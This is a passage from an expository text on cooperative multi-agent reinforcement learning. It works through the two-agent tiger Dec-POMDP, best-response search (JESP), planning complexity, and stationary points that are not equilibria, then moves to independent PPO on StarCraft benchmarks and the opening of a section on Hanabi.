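where S is the number of states, and ω_r and ω_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policies. With two states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the error can be up to 1.4 when the highest possible value is 10.

The term these effects add to the bound on the average gap does not shrink with more updates for ordinary gradient ascent, but it vanishes for natural policy gradient. In the paper's versions of the distancing and congestion games, stronger effects slowed convergence. When a perturbed environment replaced the agents' actions 15% of the time in the distancing game, the learners reached a region of stable equilibria but could keep oscillating inside it. Natural gradient methods typically converged faster.

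#### Objectives other than a sum of rewards

Barakat and colleagues extend gradient domination to agents whose objective is a concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action. A team might try to cover an area evenly, an objective that can't be written as a fixed reward per step. The Nash equilibria are again exactly the stationary points if the team visits every state. They point out that the gradient domination inequality is weaker than the single-agent version because it holds only for one agent at a time, so the faster last-policy convergence rates known for one agent don't carry over directly.

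#### Learning from a neighbourhood

Zhang, Shi and colleagues study agents in a network who learn from their neighbours' states and actions and approximate their Q-values with linear functions. They prove a rate at which the gradient of the team's reward shrinks as the number of samples grows, up to errors from the approximation and from ignoring distant agents. Because of the two-action game, they do not claim that the agents approach the best joint policy. They do prove this for a modified objective with a strong bonus for random behaviour. That result belongs with their example of agents that cannot see the full state.

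## The two-agent tiger problem: best responses when each agent hears something different

In every case so far, the agents could look at the full state before they acted. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), took that away in a small game that has since become a standard test. Two agents stand in a corridor facing two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. They share one reward:

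| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears a growl from the left or the right. Each growl comes from the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of what the other agent hears. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the sounds at that step carry no information. The agents cannot talk or see each other's actions. The game lasts a fixed number of steps, without discounting.

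The tiger problem is a decentralised POMDP. This model extends the multi-agent MDP with a set of possible observations for each agent, a rule O(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′) that gives the probability of each combination of observations when joint action a leads to state s′, and a probability distribution over starting states. Agent i's policy maps its own history of observations and actions to an action. If every agent's observation reveals the state, the model reduces to a multi-agent MDP. In the tiger problem, even the two growls together do not reveal the state, because both are wrong at once 2.25% of the time.

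### One growl each

Suppose the game lasts two steps. Each agent listens once and then opens the door its growl did not come from. The second step has three possible outcomes:

- both are right, with probability 0.7225, which contributes 14.45
- both are wrong, with probability 0.0225, which contributes −1.13
- they open different doors, with probability 0.255, which contributes −25.5.

The expected payoff of opening is therefore about −12.2, on top of the 2 they paid to listen. Listening again would cost only 2.

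If the agents could compare growls, they would agree 74.5% of the time. The tiger would then be where they both heard it with probability 0.97, and opening the other door would be worth about 17.9. When they disagreed, they would know nothing and could listen again for −2. Agents who could see the tiger would do better still, since they would both open the treasure door at every step. That joint action is the only optimal one in each state, so separate greedy choices would always succeed. The best total over two steps depends on what the agents know:

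| What the agents know | Best total |
|---|---|
| Both see the tiger | 40 |
| They share their growls | 10.8 |
| Each hears only its own growl | −4 |

The agents lose partly because they hear poorly and partly because each may act on a growl that contradicts its partner's. If the penalty for opening different doors were less than 60 instead of 100, the agents would do better to open doors based on their own growls than to listen a second time. With the penalty at 100, this would be true only if the growls were correct more than 90% of the time.

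Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with two rescuers who each receive a signal, correct 80% of the time, about which of two doors hides a victim. They score 10 points if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for splitting up, they should follow their signals, and they average 5.36 points. If they lose 20, they should ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. A learner that ignores its observations may therefore have found the optimal policy.

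With a third step, the tiger agents can act on what they hear. Each listens twice, then opens a door only if its own two growls agree, and otherwise listens again. An agent's two growls agree on the correct side with probability 0.7225 and on the wrong side with probability 0.0225. The first two steps give a total reward of −4 and the third gives 9.19 on average, so the expected total is 5.19, the highest any joint policy can achieve in three steps.

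### The optimum is still an equilibrium

As in the left-or-right game, an optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, because any switch that helped one agent would give the team a better joint policy. Garrido-Merchán proves this for every decentralised POMDP. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, had already proved it for a narrower class in which agents such as planetary rovers work separately and only the reward connects them.

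The argument doesn't depend on what the agents observe. It compares whole policies by their expected total reward from the starting distribution, which is defined for policies that map histories to actions as well as for policies that map states to actions.

### What a best response has to track

Acting on the optimum is harder, because the agents no longer see a shared state that they could look up in a table of Q-values. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) describes this as the lack of any common signal on which the agents could condition their actions. An agent could store the Q-values of a team whose members share what they hear, but it would know only half of the input. If each agent assumes that its partner heard the same thing, each opens a door based on its own growl, and the result is the −12.2 above.

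Each agent also has to remember its earlier growl to use the three-step policy, which depends on whether two growls agree.

To choose a best response, an agent needs to know its partner's policy and must estimate what the partner has heard. Suppose agent 1 has heard a growl on the left, and agent 2's policy is to listen once and then open on its own growl. Agent 1 considers four possibilities:

| Tiger | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Agent 2 will open |
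|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 | Right |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | Left |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | Right |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 | Left |

With this partner, opening the right door is worth −12.2, opening the left door −78.3 and listening −7.5, so agent 1 should listen. To work this out, agent 1 needs both its belief that the tiger is on the left, 0.85, and the probability that agent 2 heard the opposite, which determines how likely the two are to open different doors.

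This reasoning could go on forever, since agent 2's choice might depend on what it thinks agent 1 heard, and so on. Fixing agent 2's policy prevents this, because the policy is a known function of the growls agent 2 hears. Agent 1 then only needs the probabilities of those growls.

### Alternating best responses

The algorithm that Nair and colleagues built on this idea is called joint equilibrium-based search for policies, or JESP. It is the best-response path from the turn-taking case, but a planner that knows all the probabilities follows it before the agents start to act:

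1. The planner starts from an arbitrary joint policy.
2. It fixes agent 2's policy. Agent 1 now faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the one-agent version of the model. Its hidden state is the tiger's position together with the growls agent 2 has heard.
3. The planner finds agent 1's best policy for this problem.
4. It fixes the new policy and does the same for agent 2, and continues in turn until no agent can improve.

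The search ends at a Nash equilibrium, as any best-response path does when the agents share a reward. The planner then gives each agent its policy, so the agents don't have to choose between equilibria themselves.

In the two-step game, suppose both agents initially plan to listen once and then open based on their own growl, for a total of −14.2. Agent 1's best response is to listen twice, which raises the total to −9.5. Agent 2's best response is then also to listen twice, which raises the total to −4, the optimum, and the search stops. In the three-step game, a planner could start with both agents always listening, for a total of −6. Agent 1's best response is to open after two matching growls, even though its partner will be listening, and this raises the total to −0.28. Agent 2's best response is then to adopt the same rule, which raises the total to 5.19.

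For the three-step game, Nair and colleagues report about 4 million policy evaluations for an exhaustive search and 7,000 for JESP, roughly as many as searching one agent's 2,187 policies three times. That version of JESP tried every policy of the agent whose turn it was and took more than five minutes. A second version works backwards from the last step over agent 1's beliefs about the pair in step 2. It solved the three-step game in less time than they could measure, and a seven-step game in 30 seconds.

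They report −6 as the optimal value for three steps, which cannot be right for the payoffs they print. The team earns −6 by always listening, and that policy is not even an equilibrium. An exact search by Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005), in *MAA\**, gives 5.19.

#### Stopping at a poor equilibrium

Nair and colleagues also tried a second version of the payoffs, in which the agents lose nothing if they open the right-hand door together and find the tiger. A team that always opens that door earns 10 per step on average, or 20 over two steps. JESP sometimes stopped at −4, with both agents listening twice. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the average payoff for that step is −46 at the first step and −7.5 after a growl, so neither agent gains by leaving this equilibrium on its own. Restarting the search from other random policies found the policy worth 20.

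There are worse equilibria, even with the original payoffs. Suppose both agents always open the left door, which earns them −15 per step on average. If one agent listens instead, the average falls to −46, and if it opens the right door, the reward is −100. Listening doesn't help it later either, because its partner keeps opening a door, so the tiger keeps moving and the growls give no useful information. Each agent is therefore playing a best response to the other. Szer and colleagues remark that the value of a JESP equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

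In *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, You, Thomas and colleagues (2021) measured how often this matters in a game that never ends, with γ = 0.9. Histories in such a game grow without limit, so a policy cannot list them all. Each agent instead uses a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed set of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and the next observation determines the next node. When the planner computes a best response, the hidden state includes the partner's current node instead of the partner's history.

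With exact best responses, this search also ends at an equilibrium, though only among controllers of the permitted size. In the experiments, You and colleagues used an approximate solver and kept a new controller only if it improved the team's value. The results for the tiger problem were:

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| One random start, averaged over 500 runs | −35.47 |
| Best of 100 random starts, averaged over 5 runs | 13.44 |
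| Start from the policy of a team that shares its growls | 13.44 |
| Near-optimal solver | 13.45 |

A team that always listened would get −20, so a single start did worse on average than never opening a door. Always opening the left door gives −150, and a few runs ending at equilibria like that would be enough to pull the average down.

Starting from a shared-growl policy took about 200 seconds, compared with more than 12,000 for the 100 restarts. But the same method did badly on a problem with two recycling robots, ending at 25.65 or 26.57 depending on how the planner converted the shared policy into separate ones. A single random start averaged 30.60 on that problem, and the optimum is about 31.93. A policy that works well when agents share their observations can therefore be a poor starting point when they don't.

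Researchers still use the method. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) extends it to problems where the planner has only a simulator, and *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents alternating best responses as a general framework for finding equilibria.

### How hard it is to find the optimum

Finding the best joint policy means searching over histories. In the tiger problem, an agent with T steps must choose an action for the empty history, for each of the 2 possible first growls, for each of the 4 possible pairs, and so on. That is 2ᵀ − 1 choices with three options each:

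| Steps | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Evaluated by MAA\* | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 | 252 | −4.00 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4.8 million | 105,228 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 14.3 million | 206 trillion | 944,512,102 | 4.80 |

MAA\*, the algorithm of Szer and colleagues, builds joint policies one step at a time. It scores an unfinished policy by its value so far plus what the team could earn if the state were revealed from then on. That score is never too low, so the planner can safely drop any unfinished policy whose score is below the value of a complete one. For example, a team that opens different doors at the first of two steps can end with at most −100 + 20 = −80, so the planner never extends that policy. Even so, the four-step game took up to several hours. (Its best value is below the three-step one because the agents must act at every step and have no free action. Listening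 three times and opening only if all three growls agree achieves the 4.80.)

A team that could see the tiger would need only 18 Q-values per step, one for each combination of the two states and nine joint actions. In general, planning in a multi-agent MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no such method exists for decentralised POMDPs, even with two agents. Deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total is NEXP-complete, provided that the game has fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time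 algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP. The best algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exponential time is enough for a single agent with partial observations.

The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill a grid so that neighbouring tiles match. In the game, each agent receives one grid position, bit by bit, and then names a tile type for it. Neither agent sees the other's position. If the two positions are the same, the agents must name the same tile type, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must match. The reward is 0 if the answers meet these conditions and −1 otherwise.

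Since either agent could receive any position, the agents can guarantee a reward of 0 only if both have memorised the same complete, correct tiling. For a grid with 1,024 cells on each side, the game takes about 40 steps, but a policy has to cover more than a million cells. A short game with few states can therefore require a very large policy. If the agents could see both positions, they would only have to agree on two matching tiles.

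With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable under several standard criteria, so no algorithm can solve every instance.

#### Problems with a helpful structure

Becker and colleagues consider an easier special case, in which two rovers each see only their own situation and cannot affect each other's. Each rover has its own rewards, and some pairs of events, such as photographing two sides of the same rock, give the team an extra reward or a penalty. One rover's policy therefore affects the other's best response only through the probabilities of those events. Their algorithm finds every policy of rover 1 that is a best response to some combination of these probabilities, computes rover 2's best response to each, and keeps the best pair. The optimal joint policy must be among these pairs because it is an equilibrium. Unlike JESP, which follows a single path from one starting point,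 this algorithm covers all of rover 1's possible best responses.

If the rewards are independent too, the problem splits into one ordinary MDP per agent, as Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) point out in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*.

### A Bellman equation for the planner

The planner can recover an equation like Bellman's by using the occupancy state as its state. An occupancy state is the joint probability distribution over the true state and all the agents' histories. In the tiger problem, it has eight entries after both agents have listened once. For example, the probability is 0.361 that the tiger is on the left and both agents heard it on the left, and 0.064 that the tiger is on the left and only agent 1 heard it there.

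The planner's action is a joint decision rule δ, which tells each agent what to do for each history it might have. After one growl, each agent has nine possible rules, so the planner has 81 pairs. The pair in which both agents open on their own growl earns −12.2, and the pair in which both always listen earns −2. The best value from occupancy state ξ at step t satisfies

V_t(ξ) = max [ R(ξ, δ) + V_{t+1}(ξ′) ]

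The maximum is over joint decision rules δ. R(ξ, δ) is the expected reward, and ξ′ is the next occupancy state. Because ξ is a distribution that already accounts for the randomness, ξ and δ determine ξ′ exactly, so the equation doesn't need the sum over next states found in the ordinary Bellman equation. Garrido-Merchán credits the theorem to Dibangoye and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that this problem has the same optimal value as the decentralised POMDP and that its optimal solution gives an optimal joint policy.

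The difficulty is now the size of the tables. At the third step of the tiger problem, each agent has four possible histories and 81 rules, so the planner must compare 6,561 pairs of rules. At the fourth step it must compare about 43 million.

Each step of this calculation resembles one of Boutilier's state games, except that the players have private information, which makes it a Bayesian game. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a planner with the optimal Q-values can find an optimal joint policy by solving these games from the first step to the last. They also show that computing those Q-values is infeasible for all but the smallest problems. Planners therefore often use the Q-values of a team that shares its observations or sees the state, which are never lower than the optimal ones. In the two-step tiger problem, the optimal value is −4, but sharing observations gives 10.8 and seeing the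 state gives 40.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) lets the planner choose the agents' decision rules one after another. The planner still finds an optimal joint policy because it values the first agent's rule by the best result the remaining agents can achieve after it. Bertsekas's agent-by-agent method is similar but can stop at a suboptimal policy.

#### What everyone knows

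Agents often share some of their information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) handles such cases with an imaginary coordinator that knows only the information all the agents share. Good actions also depend on what each agent knows privately, so the coordinator gives each agent a prescription instead of an action. A prescription is a function from the agent's private information to an action. The coordinator is a single decision maker with partial observations, so the usual methods for POMDPs apply. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis proposed this approach, and *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) explains it.

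Suppose each agent in the tiger problem learns its partner's growl after a one-step delay. The latest growl is then each agent's only private information, so the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs of prescriptions at every step, however long the game lasts. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator knows only its own past prescriptions, and its belief is the occupancy state.

### Why separate learners can't use it

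A planner computes occupancy states before the game and gives each agent a finished policy. Agents that learn separately cannot compute these states, because they depend on the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner doesn't know, and on every agent's current decision rule, which keeps changing and which the other agents can't see. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) stresses that the occupancy state is generally neither public nor available to the players during play.

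Even if the agents knew the occupancy state and the value function, each would control only half of the decision rule, so ties would cause the same problem as in the left-or-right game. In the second version of the payoffs, as Szer and colleagues describe it, the agents are not penalized for opening the tiger's door together. Always opening left and always opening right are then equally good, at 10 per step, but the agents get −100 if they choose different doors.

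Separate learners can estimate the value of an action after each of their own histories, but these values depend on the partner's policy, as in the earlier cases. The partner's behaviour now also affects how much an agent can learn about where the tiger is. A growl is informative only if both agents listened. When an agent listens while its partner picks among the three actions at random, the growl comes from the correct side only 62% of the time, compared with 85% when the partner listens too. Early in training, therefore, the growls an agent hears are weak evidence of the tiger's location, and its value estimates give it little reason to act on them.

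## Learning from local observations: when a stationary point is not an equilibrium

In the gradient case, agents that see the full state and visit every state can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, though possibly a poor one. Agents that see only part of the state lose this guarantee. Zhang, Shi and colleagues give an example in which every agent's gradient is zero, yet one agent could increase the team's reward by changing its policy alone.

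### A game with a blind agent

Agent 1 goes left or right at every step. Its choices move agent 2, which has no choices of its own, between three positions:

| Agent 2's position | Next position if agent 1 goes left | Next position if agent 1 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

The team receives a reward of 1 for each step agent 2 spends at L or R, and 0 for each step at M. Agent 1 can't see where agent 2 is and keeps no record of its own moves, so its policy is a single number, the probability p of going left. The objective is to maximize the long-run average reward per step.

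Let d(L), d(M) and d(R) be the shares of time agent 2 spends at each position. In the long run it must move from M to L as often as from L to M, so p × d(M) = (1 − p) × d(L). Likewise, (1 − p) × d(M) = p × d(R). The three shares add up to 1, which gives an average reward of

J(p) = 1 − d(M) = 1 − p(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − p))

At p = ½, agent 2 spends a third of its time at each position and the team earns 2/3. The game is symmetric, so the slope of J is zero there, and agent 2 has no policy to adjust. The joint policy is therefore a stationary point. But if agent 1 changes to p = ¼, the team earns 10/13, so the Nash gap is at least 4/39. Zhang and colleagues use only this lower bound, which is enough for their argument. The full gap is 1/3, because if agent 1 always goes right, agent 2 reaches R within two steps and stays there, and the team earns 1.

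An agent that could see everything would also earn 1 at best. Agent 1's blindness therefore costs the team nothing at the optimum.

### Why the slopes cancel

Zhang and colleagues use softmax policies, in which an agent stores a parameter θ for each action and chooses the action with probability proportional to e^θ. For an agent i that observes oᵢ, the slope for action aᵢ is

Σ d(s) πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) Āᵢ(s, aᵢ)

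The sum runs over every state s in which the agent observes oᵢ, and Āᵢ is the action's advantage, averaged over the other agents' actions. At p = ½, the advantage of going left is +⅓ when agent 2 is at L, 0 at M and −⅓ at R. The slope is therefore

⅓ × ½ × (⅓ + 0 − ⅓) = 0

If agent 1 could see agent 2's position, it would have separate slopes for going left, +1/18 at L and −1/18 at R, and would soon learn to keep agent 2 at whichever end it had reached. The proof that a stationary point is an equilibrium relies on this freedom to adjust each state separately. A blind agent lacks it, because going left more often at L means going left more often at R too.

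Zhang and colleagues point out that the slopes would cancel even if agent 1 learned from exact Q-values for the full state, because its policy can't distinguish the positions.

The coin toss is no longer a stationary point if agent 1 remembers its last move. When agent 1 has been tossing a fair coin and has just gone left, agent 2 is at L with probability 2/3 and at M with probability 1/3, so going left again has an average advantage of 2/9. After a move to the right, going left has an average advantage of −2/9. Following the slopes therefore makes agent 1 more likely to repeat its last move. Amato notes that policies based on only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

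### Local optima that are not equilibria

Even without memory, a learner would probably not stay at p = ½. J is lowest there, so any disturbance starts the agent moving towards one of the ends. The example shows that a joint policy with zero slope need not be an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that learners get stuck.

If L pays 0.8 instead of 1, agent 1 can get stuck with a worse policy. Always going left earns 0.8, and going right occasionally only sends agent 2 to M, where it earns nothing. If agent 1 starts with p above 0.58, it therefore ends up always going left, although always going right would earn 1. Agent 1 could gain this extra 0.2 without agent 2 changing, but only by making a large change to its own policy, whereas in the two-action game the agents at the worse equilibrium had to change together to improve.

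Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014; first published in 2000) had already proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that a stationary point can fail to be an equilibrium. They consider agents that share a reward but receive different observations, and each agent follows the gradient of the shared value with respect to its own policy. As in the potential games, simultaneous updates amount to gradient ascent on the joint policy, so the team climbs towards a local optimum of the shared value.

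They then compare local optima with Nash equilibria in both directions:

- **Some local optima are not equilibria.** Suppose each agent's policy has one parameter. With agent 2's parameter fixed, the team's value may have two peaks as agent 1's parameter varies. Gradient learners can stop at the lower peak, while agent 1 would gain by jumping to the higher one. Peshkin and colleagues describe the shape of such a value function without giving a game that has it, but the game in which L pays 0.8 is one.
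- **Every strict equilibrium is a local optimum.** The proof of this claim has a gap. It shows that the value falls when either agent changes alone, and concludes that it falls in every direction. Take a value of 3w₁w₂ − w₁² − w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are the agents' parameters. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, either agent lowers the value by moving alone, but the value rises if both move by the same amount. Such an equilibrium is a stationary point but not a local optimum.

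An optimal equilibrium is always a local optimum, since no joint policy is worth more.

Peshkin and colleagues tested their learners on Boutilier's game, in which both agents see the full state and agent 1 chooses between a safe and a risky branch. In their version, the safe branch gives a reward of 5, and the risky branch gives 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium whenever agent 2 would choose action a with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 on the risky branch. The learners first moved towards such a policy, but in all ten runs their reward ended close to 10. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly 0, so agent 1 still occasionally took the risky branch. This gave agent 2 a small incentive to commit to one action, and once it had, the risky branch became the better choice.

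### Adding a bonus for randomness

Zhang and colleagues address this by adding an entropy bonus for every agent, multiplied by a weight ι, to the objective. The entropy of a policy measures how random it is. It is 0 for a deterministic choice and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Each local state counts towards the bonus by a fixed amount, however often the agent visits it.

Entropy is a concave function of the action probabilities, so its graph curves downwards everywhere. If ι is large enough, this outweighs any upward curve in J. The combined objective then has a single peak, and agents that follow its slope have nowhere else to stop. The theorem has several conditions:

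- ι must exceed a bound on the curvature of J, divided by the smallest of the fixed state weights.
- Every action must keep at least some minimum probability throughout training.
- Under every policy, the team must keep returning to all its states and forget its starting state at a steady rate.
- An agent's influence on others must fade quickly with distance in the network.

Under these conditions, the agents' latest joint policy, not just the best one so far, gets close to maximizing the combined objective. The remaining error depends on how well the agents' value estimates can represent the true values and on how many distant agents they ignore.

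The theorem does not guarantee how much reward the agents earn at that peak. In the blind agent's game, once ι exceeds 8/9, the remedy leaves the combined objective with a single peak at p = ½, the worst policy in the game. With ι = 0.5, the objective still has two peaks, at p = 0.13 and p = 0.87. Agent 1 would earn 0.87 at either, but the theorem does not apply.

The remedy works better in the two-action game, where the reward is 2 if both agents choose a and 1 if both choose b. With ι = 1, the only peak is where each agent chooses a with probability 0.80, so agents that would have been stuck at b end with a reward of 1.33. If they then dropped the bonus, ordinary gradient steps would take them to the optimum, though the theorem doesn't cover this second stage. With ι = 2.5, their reward at the peak would be only 0.84, less than the 1 they would get at b. Zhang and colleagues call the method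 a remedy and not a universal fix, because the bonus has to be strong.

### Teams for which agent-by-agent optimality is enough

Roy Radner proved in 1962 that some teams whose members have different information have no such traps. In his setting, each agent observes its own signal and then chooses a number, once. If the team's payoff is a smooth, concave function of all the agents' choices together, and some technical conditions hold, any joint policy that no agent can improve alone is optimal.

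If no agent can gain alone, the payoff does not slope upward when only one agent changes its policy. Because the payoff is smooth, its slope when several agents change together is the sum of their separate slopes, so it does not slope upward in any joint direction either. A concave payoff never rises above its tangent, so no other joint policy can be better.

For example, suppose a hidden quantity is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of two agents receives a signal that is correct 85% of the time, as in the tiger problem. Each agent chooses a number, and the team's loss is the squared difference between the sum of the two numbers and the hidden quantity. If agent 2 always chooses 0, agent 1's best response is 0.7 times its signal. Agent 2's best response to that is 0.357 times its own signal. As the agents continue to take turns, the next multipliers are 0.525 and 0.443, and both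 settle at 0.470, which is optimal. The average loss is then 0.34, compared with 0.51 when only one agent uses its signal.

The payoff must be both concave and smooth. Suppose two agents push a cart with forces between 0 and 1, and the payoff equals the weaker force. This payoff is concave but not smooth, and any two equal forces form an equilibrium, including 0 and 0. The tiger agents choose between doors, with no option in between. They could choose probabilities instead, but the expected payoff is then generally not concave in both agents' probabilities together, as in the two-action game, where it has two peaks.

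### Separate states and short memories

Radner's agents act only once. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, prove a result for agents that act repeatedly. Each agent has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and receives noisy observations of it. The agents affect one another only through their rewards, as when several devices transmit over a shared channel. The rewards must have a potential at every step, which shared rewards always do.

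Separate dynamics rule out the problem in the blind agent's game, where agent 1 controlled a state that only agent 2 had. An agent still can't see the others' states, but it can't influence them either, so averaging over them only changes its expected reward.

The agent must still work out its own state from its observations. Jordan and Kamgarpour let it act on a window of its last m observations and the actions between them. This is accurate enough if old information loses its value, a condition called filter stability. The condition requires that when two histories lead to different beliefs about the state, the same action and observation shrink the distance between those beliefs to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value, for some fixed ρ above 0.

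The tiger problem fails this condition. Suppose one listener assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left and another assigns 0.85. After both hear a growl from the right, their probabilities are 0.15 and 0.5, which are just as far apart as before. Filter stability requires states that change unpredictably and observations that are noisy.

Two further assumptions ensure that the agents collect enough data. Every observation must have some minimum probability in every state, and the agents' own policies must visit the windows that their best responses would visit. Each agent repeatedly estimates the transitions and rewards for its windows and moves its policy a small step towards the best response. With high probability, at least one joint policy in the run is close to a Nash equilibrium, even when agents may deviate to policies that use the full history. The theorem doesn't identify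 which policy this is, and the equilibrium may be poor.

The required number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but the windows can be expensive. For a game of 50 steps with rewards of at most 1 per step, the window adds at most

8 × 50² × (1 − ρ)^(m−1)

to the Nash gap. To keep this below 1, the agents need a window of 6 observations if ρ = 0.9 and 16 if ρ = 0.5. With two actions and two observations, an agent has 2,048 possible windows in the first case and about 2 billion in the second.

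### Predators and footballers with poor sight

Most learners that researchers test meet none of these conditions. Matignon and colleagues had four predators surround a prey on a 7 × 7 grid whose edges wrap around. Each predator saw only the direction (one of eight) of the prey and its three teammates, and whether each was near or far. That gives 16 possible observations of each and 65,536 combinations, so an agent's table had about 330,000 entries.

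Each of the five runs lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps. Distributed Q-learners, which never lower a value, failed to coordinate. Because one observation covers many true positions, an action's outcome seems random, which misleads optimistic learners here as it did in Boutilier's game. Plain Q-learners made their first captures only after more than 5,000 trials. Their captures then rose quickly, but their policies remained unstable. Hysteretic learners began capturing at about the same time but improved slowly. WoLF-PHC had the best average, with around 100 captures per trial in three runs and none in the other two. But in the penalty and climbing games with fixed rewards, optimistic learners did better than plain learners.

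Peshkin and colleagues found that policy search worked better than Q-learning in a small football game. Two learners played one of three fixed opponents on a 6 × 5 grid, and each saw only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. A central Q-learner that received both agents' observations sometimes found a good policy and sometimes a bad one. The independent gradient learners did considerably better, even though each acted only on its own current observation. They also relied on each other, and did much worse against two of the opponents when they could not pass. Giving each agent a four-state memory made little difference on such a small field.

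### Independent PPO on StarCraft

With neural networks, the best-known success of independent learning is on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained agents with independent PPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. Once an action has become 20% more or less likely than when the agent collected the data, the agent gains nothing by changing its probability further in that direction. Each agent estimated values from its own recent observations, whereas MAPPO estimates them from the full state.

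On three difficult maps, independent PPO had median win rates of 80%, 60% and 90%, compared with 0%, 9% and 80% that a separate team had reported for MAPPO. Without PPO's limit on policy updates, the agents did poorly on all six maps used to test this, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit suppresses disastrous updates while the other agents are changing.

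They conclude that the obstacles in the climbing and penalty games are absent from these maps, perhaps because a battle spreads a difficult joint decision over many easier steps. In a separate test, independent PPO was still prone to relative overgeneralisation. The agents also shared network parameters, so they weren't fully independent.

Success on these maps may also be weak evidence that agents can act on local observations. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that saw only the time step and their own identity number. Such agents can only play back a fixed sequence of actions. They won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four. The original maps always start with the same units in the same places, so a memorised sequence often works.

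Three of those four maps are the ones where independent PPO had done so well, so memorised sequences probably don't explain its best results. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the restricted agents might have failed to find a fixed sequence that works.

### Tasks that need the observations

Ellis and colleagues built a new version in which the units and starting positions change in every battle. Agents that observed only the time step could no longer learn to win. In a harder variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it, so the others depend on that agent's behaviour. The leading algorithms struggled with many of the new scenarios.

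The same problem occurs outside StarCraft. In a case study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that agents trained together often settle on conventions that depend on neither their observations nor their memory. Such conventions may still be optimal, as they were for the two rescuers. The paper attributes the problem to benchmarks that allow these conventions, not to the algorithms.

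Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks, including both StarCraft versions. They trained independent PPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory and compared the returns. Every trained policy depended on its history to some extent, but agents needed memory for high returns in only 43% of the scenarios. These tests measure only what trained agents use, so 43% could be an underestimate if current methods are poor at learning to use memory.

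Tessera and colleagues also measured how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past does. Among three tasks with simple moving particles, this was highest in the one where a stationary speaker saw the goal and had to guide a listener that could not see it. There, the partner's past accounted for more than 15% of the uncertainty that remained about an agent's next action given its own past. Memory also raised the return most in this task, by 14.8, compared with 6.5 and 2.5 in the other two.

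## Hanabi: when actions also carry information

The speaker in the particle task acts only to inform its partner. In the card game Hanabi, a single move often has to both change the game and inform a partner.

Two to five players share one score. They hold their cards facing outwards, so everyone can see a player's hand except that player. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card, up to 25. It starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. Under the rules in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a player does one of these on each turn:

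- **Hint:** name a colour or a rank and point out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs a token.
- **Discard:** throw away a card, which wins back a token, and draw a new one.
- **Play:** put down one of their own cards. If it isn't the next card for its stack, the team loses a life.

Hanabi is a decentralised POMDP in which players cannot see their own cards, the ones they must choose to play or discard. They may share information only through their actions in the game. A team that loses all three lives scores 0.

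### What one hint is worth

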